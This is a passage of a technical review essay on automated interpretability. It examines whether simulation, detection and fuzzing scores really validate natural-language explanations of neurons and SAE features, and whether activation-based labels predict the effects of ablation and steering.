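The table shows what three common uses require. The strict predictive view is that predicting a feature's activations is enough, without the interventions that were added later.

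| Use | What it needs from an explanation | Views that predict simulation will suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing: looking for something wrong with a model | Leads to the relevant features and passages, including problems nobody expected. Some false leads are acceptable if someone checks them. | The strict predictive view, and the pragmatic view if a separate check follows |
| Editing: changing a model's behaviour through a feature | The effects of removing or strengthening the feature, including side effects | Only the strict predictive view |
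| Trusting: concluding that a model will not do something | Every condition in which the feature fires, what it does in each, and grounds for thinking that no other part of the network could produce the behaviour | Only the strict predictive view, and only for the feature itself |

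## Does a high score show that the explanation is right?

On any of the four views, a label that describes when a feature fires should at least be true, and a high simulation score is supposed to be evidence that it is. Since 2023, researchers have tested high-scoring labels in other ways and found many more errors than you would expect from the scores.

### Three hundred high-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran the first large check in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested 300 of OpenAI's neuron explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

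The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the neuron didn't fire on one of these sentences, the explanation had wrongly predicted that it would. For the second set, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered that text. If it didn't, the explanation had missed a firing. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

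Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neurons failed to fire on more than a third of the phrases that their explanations covered, and half of their firings were on text that the explanations did not cover. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with the wrong neurons scored 0, so the real ones did contain some information.

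Among these 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Still, choosing among these explanations by simulation score would not have improved F1.

The recall figure may be unfairly low. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, and some of the firings the explanations missed may have been very weak. The precision figure doesn't have this problem, because counting weak activations as firings makes it easier for an explanation to be right.

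### Why five random texts are not enough

A label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong often, because the test may not include the texts on which the label fails. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the label is right about them. It is wrong only about texts that contain "2001", and only the five random texts could include one.

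If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If 0.1% of random texts are counterexamples, the test misses the error 99.5% of the time and gives the label a perfect score, although half of the years the label names are wrong. The test would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample.

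Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this weakness more generally. They matched each of a set of units from vision and language models with its best concept, then damaged the match in two separate tests. In one, they randomly removed half of the cases that the concept covered, and in the other, they added an equal number of random wrong cases. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

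Correlation computed on a uniform random sample fell for more than 99% of units in both tests. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for 88% of units in the test with missing cases but only 60% in the test with extra cases. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that top-and-random sampling explains why labels with very high simulation scores had such low F1 scores in the 2023 study.

Balanced accuracy, which Neuronpedia reports for fuzzing, also did badly. It fell for only 54% of units when the concept covered too much. The reason is easy to see with a feature that fires in one passage in 1,000. Suppose its label covers all of those passages and as many silent ones. On a very large random sample the label would score:

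| Measure | Correct label | Label that covers twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes because the passages the explanation wrongly covers are a tiny share of all the silent ones. About 90% of the time, a test with 100 random silent passages would include none of the wrongly covered ones.

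### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with "2024". The researchers ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the activations of some neurons, and inserted them when running the model on the 2023 prompt. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001".

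They did this for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together make up 27% of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons at random, by the score GPT-4 had given to a label about that concept, and by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant words in the test prompts. They then swapped the top 1% of each ranking, the top 6%, and so on up to all the neurons.

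In most of these tasks, neurons picked by their labels changed the answers about as often as randomly picked ones, so the labels would not have helped anyone decide which neurons to edit. Number labels did better than random selection, but still far worse than the third ranking.

The third ranking succeeded using only information about when the neurons were active, and none about causes. In the first layer, its top fifth of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the experiment doesn't show that knowing when neurons fire is useless for finding the ones that matter. The labels probably failed in large part because they were wrong about when the neurons fire. In the middle and later layers, however, swapping had an effect only when the researchers did it across several layers at once, and they found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

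### Scores that need no explanation

Test builders decide where each passage starts and ends and which tokens to mark, and these decisions can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well simple rules could perform on existing tests without using any explanation.

The main data were results from 1,001 fuzzing runs, which Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A run typically gave a language model 20 short passages in which the feature fired and five in which it did not.

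In passages where the feature fired, the software marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's highest. Passages where the feature didn't fire had no activations to use, so the software marked a fixed number of tokens in each, equal to the average number of tokens with any activation in the firing passages, rounded up. Because more tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, the non-firing passages had 3.6 marks on average and the firing ones had 1.9.

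A rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has exactly the fixed number of marks reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the explanations.

Chen had to give this rule the fixed number, which helps it a good deal. A second rule works without that number. It answers "yes" when a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. This rule scored 0.905, and on 500 new features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On the 27 runs available for the larger Gemma 2 2B, its lead over the language models was too small to be sure of.

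Other tests have similar giveaways. In Neuronpedia's stored passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token 91% of the time, so predicting that the feature fires only there gives an average correlation of 0.73. EleutherAI's delphi library currently marks the same position in every silent passage. SAEBench's detection test avoids this particular problem because it shows passages without marks.

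A scorer may not have used these cues, even though they were available. To test this, Chen marked the passages where the feature was silent in the same pattern as those where it fired. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. That model evidently hadn't been counting marks. Still, a score of 0.84 proves little by itself if a rule that ignores the explanation can do better on the same test.

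There is also no good evidence that the cues have caused features or dictionaries to be ranked in the wrong order. The one published gap between two dictionaries that Chen could retest stayed almost the same without the mark cues. But the main test for changes in feature rankings was weak. When Chen planted a cue in real data, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts.

The most encouraging result came from new passages. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text at random positions, for 49 features, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate the activations. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. With Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain some information about their features, although a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

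### When the simulator already knows the answer

A simulator can also score well by relying on what it knows about the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using the older setting where the simulator predicts a classifier's outputs rather than a feature's activations. The classifiers' tasks included guessing a person's profession from a short biography and judging whether a film review was positive.

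The classifier got half of the test items right, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. Simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of its mistakes.

Explanations produced small gains with three of the four simulators, but the fourth showed the opposite pattern. In one set of biographies, one method gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for the class *dentist*, while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the task themselves, but add that their results "do not establish that explanations are unused".

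An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_1", so that simulators couldn't just classify the input themselves. Poché and colleagues found that this raises the scores of explanations that reveal which class each code stands for. An explanation that only named the class behind each code scored higher than every real method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

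Simulators of features have much less information besides the explanation, because a passage doesn't indicate which of thousands of features to predict. The near-zero scores for shuffled explanations confirm this. But in a top-and-random test, a vague label such as "legal documents" may still let the simulator recognise the top passages, even if the label doesn't identify which words in them make the feature fire.

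This kind of credit can be large compared with the scores themselves. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen gave every token in a passage the same prediction, the passage's true average activation. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.288 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. On the new web passages, by contrast, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within a passage.

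### Repeating the test

Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of feature explanations often changed when they repeated the test with one part of the procedure altered. If a score describes a feature's explanation, it should stay about the same across these repeats. They used features from SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and separately varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations.

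They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their relative scores when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run reveals almost nothing about its score in the next, and estimates can come out slightly below 0. The researchers call anything under 0.5 poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

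| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

In the last row, simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the researchers paraphrased an explanation, but fuzzing scores did. Simulation and detection therefore seem to respond to the explanation's meaning.

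The second row is the most damaging. A feature may behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, but its score shouldn't depend on which random sample is drawn from the same corpus. With about 250 features, two top-ten lists chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation and detection, the top-ten lists from different samples overlapped about that much or less. Someone who picks the ten "best explained" features for further study may therefore be picking them more or less at random.

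These choices also affected scores more than the type of SAE did, though researchers often use the scores to compare types of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores are steadier than individual ones because the random variation partly cancels out over many features. But the differences between types of SAE were mostly small, and a type that did better on one measure didn't consistently do better on the others.

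Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether the scores are repeatable, and repeatable scores can still be wrong. A flaw present in every run, such as a shortage of counterexamples, would give the same misleading result each time, so it wouldn't show up as variation.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares explanation scores for trained and untrained networks. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

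In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained originals, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so a repeated word got different noise each time. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test wasn't giving high scores to everything.

The high-scoring explanations for the random networks may well be true. In a random network, the word "stop" still starts as the same numbers each time it appears, and an SAE can find a direction that identifies them. "The word *stop*" would then be a correct label for that direction. As evidence for this, Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, while those of the trained networks fired on a wider range in later layers.

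The experiment therefore shows that a high average score doesn't establish that training produced the features, or that the network does anything interesting with them. It isn't evidence that false labels score well. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained networks may still find meaningful features that don't show up in the averages.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model, either its directions or its pattern of activations. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about equally well in a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72, so explanation scores aren't the only measure with this weakness.

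### Bad features and bad explainers

A low score may call for a new prompt, if the explainer is at fault, or for a new SAE, if the feature is.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool to help people distinguish these cases. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, it shows 20 passages in which the feature fires, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. The tool groups phrases on which the explainers agree, in the hope that agreement indicates reliability. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours. They labelled some features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

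By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning the researchers could see no pattern in the passages. The explainers had missed a visible pattern in only 5% to 9%. This suggests that better explainers would fix only a small part of the problem.

The exact percentages aren't very reliable. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled more slowly with help from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The main finding doesn't depend entirely on the classifier, because each researcher also found two to four times as many noisy features as missed patterns among the features they labelled by hand. However, some of the features judged noisy may follow patterns that people don't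 recognise.

The automatic procedure, which used only scores and the tool's default cut-offs, passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and identified only 10% as noisy. The three researchers identified between 67% and 87%. Stricter cut-offs would let fewer noisy features through, but would also reject more good explanations. On the overall measure, each researcher's session reached between 0.37 and 0.41, only slightly better than the automatic procedure's 0.36. Combining all three sessions raised the result to 0.62, mostly because people had then labelled more of the features.

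The researchers found some faults only by comparing features. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second feature fired on "state". The label "references to 'state'" was accurate for the second feature, and a score for that feature alone would not show that the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily.

### Repairing the test

Defenders of simulation can accept nearly all of these results. The critics found the errors in OpenAI's labels by testing more predictions based on those labels, which is what the predictive view recommends. Defenders can argue that the faults are in how researchers choose passages and report scores, and that researchers can fix both.

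The simplest fix is to sample passages uniformly. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on units whose function they already knew, such as the outputs of a classifier, and measured how consistently correct labels scored above incorrect ones. Correlation scoring achieved 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, where 1 is perfect. But uniform sampling takes a lot of compute for SAE features, because they fire so rarely.

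An easier fix is to add hard negatives, the near-miss passages that EleutherAI's library can already search for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test. It uses 50 random passages in which the feature is silent, plus up to 50 in which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. The test also never uses the same model to write and judge an explanation.

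In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) gives a reason to compare features directly. Among 722 hand-labelled features, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected because the features came from two models and many layers. But the annotators' notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active mainly in algebra or in scientific text, so the shared label left out real differences.

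McCann proposes discrimination scoring. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer reads f's label and two passages, one where only f fires and one where only g does. The label gets credit if the scorer judges f more likely to fire in the first passage. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score. The method also can't distinguish two features that always fire together, like A and B in the earlier example, because no passage activates only one of them.

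Other proposals change how the test is run and reported. Chen recommends marking passages the same way whether or not the feature fires on them, cutting passages at random positions, and publishing the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. A language model's score would then count as evidence only if the model beat that rule when given the real explanation but not when given a shuffled one. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new random draws and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. Heap and colleagues recommend also reporting scores for a random network.

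Repeating the 2023 audit would be a good way to test whether these repairs work. Researchers would score explanations with the repaired test, including low-scoring ones to avoid the narrow range of the original study. A separate team that hadn't seen the test passages would then write new phrases to fit each explanation and collect new passages where the feature fires. If the repairs had worked, F1 would rise clearly with the score, and the top explanations would have precision well above 0.64 and recall well above 0.50, perhaps both around 0.9. Deliberately damaged explanations, such as "the word *stop*" for the feature that fires only with "don't" or "won't", should always score lower than the originals. The top-ranked features should also stay largely the same with a new sample of passages.

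If the new scores were repeatable but the top explanations still did badly in the audit, the explanations themselves would probably be at fault. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this covers mozzarella. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Changing the test passages can't settle what such an explanation predicts, so someone would have to rewrite it before anyone could tell whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better than English for writing explanations.

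## Editing: does knowing when a feature fires tell you what changing it will do?

When Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, OpenAI's labels were little help in finding neurons that changed the answer. But many of those labels were also wrong about when the neurons fire. To separate these problems, suppose a label is right about when a feature fires in every possible passage, as "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" is for the "stop" feature. An engineer is considering removing that feature to keep the model from continuing "don't stop" with "believing".

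The engineer can use the label to work out where removing the feature could change the model's output. Ablation subtracts the feature's activation times its direction, so it subtracts nothing where the activation is zero. The output for a text that mentions only bus stops will therefore be unchanged. But the engineer can't predict from the label whether ablation will make "believing" more likely, less likely or neither after "don't stop". With steering, the engineer can't even use the label to work out where the output could change, since researchers usually add the direction whether or not the feature is active.

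In Woodward's terms, the engineer needs a second generalisation, about how the output responds to changes in the activation.

### The same observations, different effects

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observing a network as it processes natural text is not, in general, enough to determine what an intervention will do. The proof covers observers who see the network's outputs as well as its activations, which is more than a simulation test provides.

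Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is 0 on every natural input. One network outputs h₁ and another outputs h₁ + 5h₂, so they give the same output on every natural input. When h₁ is 3, for example, both output 3. If researchers then raise h₂ by 1, the first network still outputs 3, but the second outputs 8.

The same thing can happen with features that fire often, which people are more likely to want to edit than a number that is always zero. Consider the earlier features A and B, whose activations, a and b, are equal on all natural text. Let h₁ be their average, (a + b)/2, and h₂ their difference, a − b, which is therefore 0 on that text. Raising B alone by 1 raises h₁ by 0.5 and lowers h₂ by 1. The first network's output then rises by 0.5, while the second's falls by 4.5. So even a label that perfectly predicts B's activation doesn't determine whether raising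 B will raise or lower the output.

Activations on natural inputs generally vary in some directions and not in others. If an edit moves the internal state, on average, even slightly in a direction that never varies, then its effect could have any value, because for each value there is a way the later layers could respond that produces it and still matches all the observed outputs.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the observed directions, partly because the samples were small. Each group had at most eleven prompts, and eleven points can differ along at most ten independent directions, in a space with thousands. More text would reveal more directions, but no amount of it would separate A from B.

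The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know how the later layers respond to the change. Researchers who have the network's weights can calculate that response, so they can still work out what the change will do.

### Gradients and straight lines

The tool for this calculation is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each number in the internal state. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for a prompt. If H is the internal state, F(H) the output and Δ(H) the planned edit, the predicted average effect over prompts is

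α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)].

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient's predictions with predictions from observation alone. For the latter, they fitted a straight line across prompts, relating the output to how far the internal state at the last token extends along the feature's direction. They then ablated single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When an ablation changed the probability of the answer, the gradient correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the straight line.

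Random guessing would get 50%, so the second figure looks suspiciously low. The line uses only the last token, and many of the features fire only earlier in the prompt. The line then predicts no change, which counts as a miss. A perfect activation label wouldn't have this weakness, because it covers every token. Averaging over all the tokens removed most of the problem, but the resulting lines still exaggerated the effects overall. In the median case, the local effect of steering was only 3% to 5% as large as the original line implied.

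Part of the error arises because the output doesn't change at a constant rate as a feature's activation changes, so a slope fitted across prompts can differ from the slope at any one of them. Another part comes from features that rise and fall together. If feature A affects the output and always accompanies feature B, then B looks influential too.

The network may also be most sensitive to a feature on the prompts where the feature is least active, and so where ablation removes the least. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, while the output's sensitivity to it is 0 on the first and 3 on the second. Multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average sensitivity of 1.5 gives a predicted drop in output of 1.5, but removing the feature has no effect on either prompt.

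These errors affect which feature someone would choose to edit. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first hardly changed this probability, but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results. However, the gradient identified the candidate with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, the observational ranking in 3 and the straight line in 1.

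Gradients should predict the effects of small steering changes, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Their success with ablation is more informative because removing a feature can be a large change. But a gradient is a list of numbers for one prompt, and an engineer who relies on it may not know why the edit works or whether it will work on other prompts.

### A lie detector's features

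*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a case closer to safety work. The researchers started from a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the internal state of Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly, with "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

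Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The gap was narrower on statements not used for the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%.

In a sample of 800 statements, the edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This imbalance would have surprised anyone who hoped the edit would make the model honest. The model's accuracy did not improve. "Truth" might be a fair label for what the probe detects, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what this edit does.

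However, editing features chosen by a different rule, which also considered how active each feature was, flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the features most aligned with the probe. So knowing about activations did help Tiwari and colleagues find features that affect the answers.

### Do better-explained dictionaries steer better?

None of these experiments scored written explanations, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly compared explanation scores with steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they computed SAEBench's detection score and a steering score.

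To get the steering score, they steered the model with a feature while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 for whether they included the feature's concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. An answer that is full of the concept but unreadable therefore earns nothing.

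The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that for two SAEs picked at random, the one with the better explanation score also steers better about 65% of the time. This weak positive correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, reaching 0.54 with about 50 features active per token. With 520 or more active, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

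Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, a test that doesn't use the label. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. They report that the link with explanation scores then disappeared, with a correlation of −0.07.

That second correlation is between explanation scores and the percentage gain from selection, so it doesn't show that explanation scores are unrelated to how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a better-explained SAE's from 0.20 to 0.36. The first gains more, 100% against 80%, but the second still steers better.

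Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, whereas an engineer has to choose a feature within one. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result about individual features. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations that scored better on activations tended to score slightly worse on a test of what the feature does. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that choosing features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer toward it.

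### Features that read and features that write

One reason for the weak link may be that features have different roles. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which push the model toward particular words.

They find a feature's associated words with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, the one that turns an internal state into scores for every token, directly to the feature's direction. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the words the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and record the best-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability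 p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

(1 − r/V) · p

with and without the amplification. The output score is the difference.

Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to show the reverse.

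For example, one feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school school school". Steering with a layer 22 feature that had a high output score produced readable sentences about hair. Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a failure because steering with it never produced meaningful text about the concept. But the model behaved as if it had just read "primary", and someone given only the label "the word *primary*" might well have guessed that "school" would come next.

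The split between input and output features shows that an engineer who picks a feature because it fires on a word, hoping to make the model use that word, will often pick the wrong one. It doesn't show that well-labelled features steer badly, because the input score doesn't measure how good a label is. A feature that fires on "blonde" and promotes "hair" could have an exact activation label and an input score of zero.

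Filtering by output score helped. On AxBench, the steering benchmark whose scoring method Wang and colleagues used, the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues re-ran them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
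| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper describes is relative to the first row. The filter raised the score by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other compared with the paper's own unfiltered run. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

### Adding the effect to the description

If a label omits a feature's effect on the output, researchers can try to add it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual descriptions, based on passages that activate a feature, with two output-centric kinds. One is based on the logit lens list, and the other on the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature. A language model wrote each short description from this evidence.

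They tested the descriptions in two ways:

- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.
- In the output test, researchers generate text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. The description passes if a judge can use it to pick out the right set of texts, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

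For Gemma 2 2B's main SAE features, the pass rates were:

| Evidence behind the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 57% | 49% |
| Logit lens | 50% | 57% |
| Token changes under amplification | 45% | 55% |
| All three | 67% | 65% |

Each kind of description did best on the matching test, but activation-based descriptions still scored well above chance on the output test. On SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, they passed 72% of the time, as often as descriptions based on token changes and more often than those based on the logit lens. So a description of when a feature fires will often carry some information about its effect.

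Both tests are lenient. "The word *stop*" would pass the input test for the "stop" feature if just one of the five sentences contained "don't stop". The output test requires a reader only to distinguish the feature's effect from those of two unrelated features, which is much less than an engineer needs to foresee side effects.

Combining the evidence helped on both tests, perhaps because the text that activates a feature can differ from the words the feature promotes. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The companion post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes another that fires on words such as "election" and "inauguration" and promotes "year" and "day". In a manual check of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the activating passages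 and the logit lens led to similar descriptions in 41 cases and unrelated ones in 13. In the other 46, one description was more general than the other or covered a different aspect of the feature.

Knowing what a feature does can also help predict when it fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never fired on a standard dataset and wrote prompts based on the words those features would promote. The prompts activated 62% of such features in Gemma 2 2B's main internal state, but only 9% of those in its other layers' outputs.

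### Training on one side and testing on both

If explanations that predict a feature's activations more accurately also described its effects better, training an explainer on activations should improve both. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. Its explainer model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several explanations for each feature, and another model writes texts to fit each one. The explainer learns to prefer explanations whose texts activate the feature strongly, but this feedback contains no information about the feature's effects.

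For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of this training raised the pass rate on the input test by 20 points and on the output test by 5. Some of what the explainer learned about when features fire therefore also helped it describe their effects, though the gain was only about a quarter as large. In Gemma 2 9B, the input score stayed above 80% in the deepest layers the researchers tried, while the output score fell to its lowest point. Arad and colleagues found most of the output features in those layers, so activation-based explanations seem to be least informative about effects where features are most useful for steering.

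Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, worked in the opposite direction. They gave models that accept images a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to the part that processes images, and prompted the models to describe the picture. They used the description as the feature's explanation.

They scored these explanations by what activates the feature. In one test on the model Gemma 3, an image generator drew pictures to fit each explanation. For these explanations, 68% of the time the pictures activated the feature more than random images did. The figure was 79% for explanations based on the most activating images and 84% for explanations based on both.

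Steering was weaker alone, but it avoided mistaking an animal for the background it often appears against. Pictures of branches often contain birds, so the explainer that saw only activating images described one feature as a bird on a branch, while steering led to a description of thin, tangled branches. An engineer who removed the "bird" feature to make a model ignore birds would have removed branches instead. Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, Ferrando and colleagues found that the image-based method, with one way of highlighting the images, named an animal instead of the background for 125, while steering did so for none. They didn't test whether either kind of explanation predicts the effects of an edit.

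### Is steering a fair test?

Defenders of activation labels can object that much of this evidence comes from pushing features far beyond their normal range. A label such as "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" describes when a feature fires in natural text. If the model writes nonsense when someone sets the feature to ten times its highest natural value, that doesn't show the label is wrong. The objection applies to Arad and colleagues' output score, because they amplify features by ten times the strongest activation present.

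Guo and colleagues tested predictions based on gradients, which describe how the network responds near its natural state. When they steered by an amount based on the feature's highest observed activation, the predictions nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. If a calculation from the weights stops working at that scale, it seems unreasonable to expect a short written explanation to do better.

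The objection is weaker against ablation. A sparse feature is usually zero, and the edits in the truth experiment removed only about 6% of the internal state's size on average, leaving every answer a well-formed "True" or "False". Guo and colleagues also used very small steering steps, and the straight line still failed. The problem in the toy case arises at any step size, because any change to h₂ produces a state that never occurs naturally. Switching off A while B stays on gives each feature an ordinary value, but those values never occur together in natural text.

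Defenders have a better argument in the "primary" example. Language models learn to predict what comes next, so a feature that fires on X will often promote whatever tends to follow X. A reader who knows the label and knows English could then predict "school" from "primary", or "year" from "election". This would explain why activation-based descriptions did better than chance on the output test. But such predictions should fail for features that suppress words, pass information to other features or do nothing.

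### An experiment to separate the two readings

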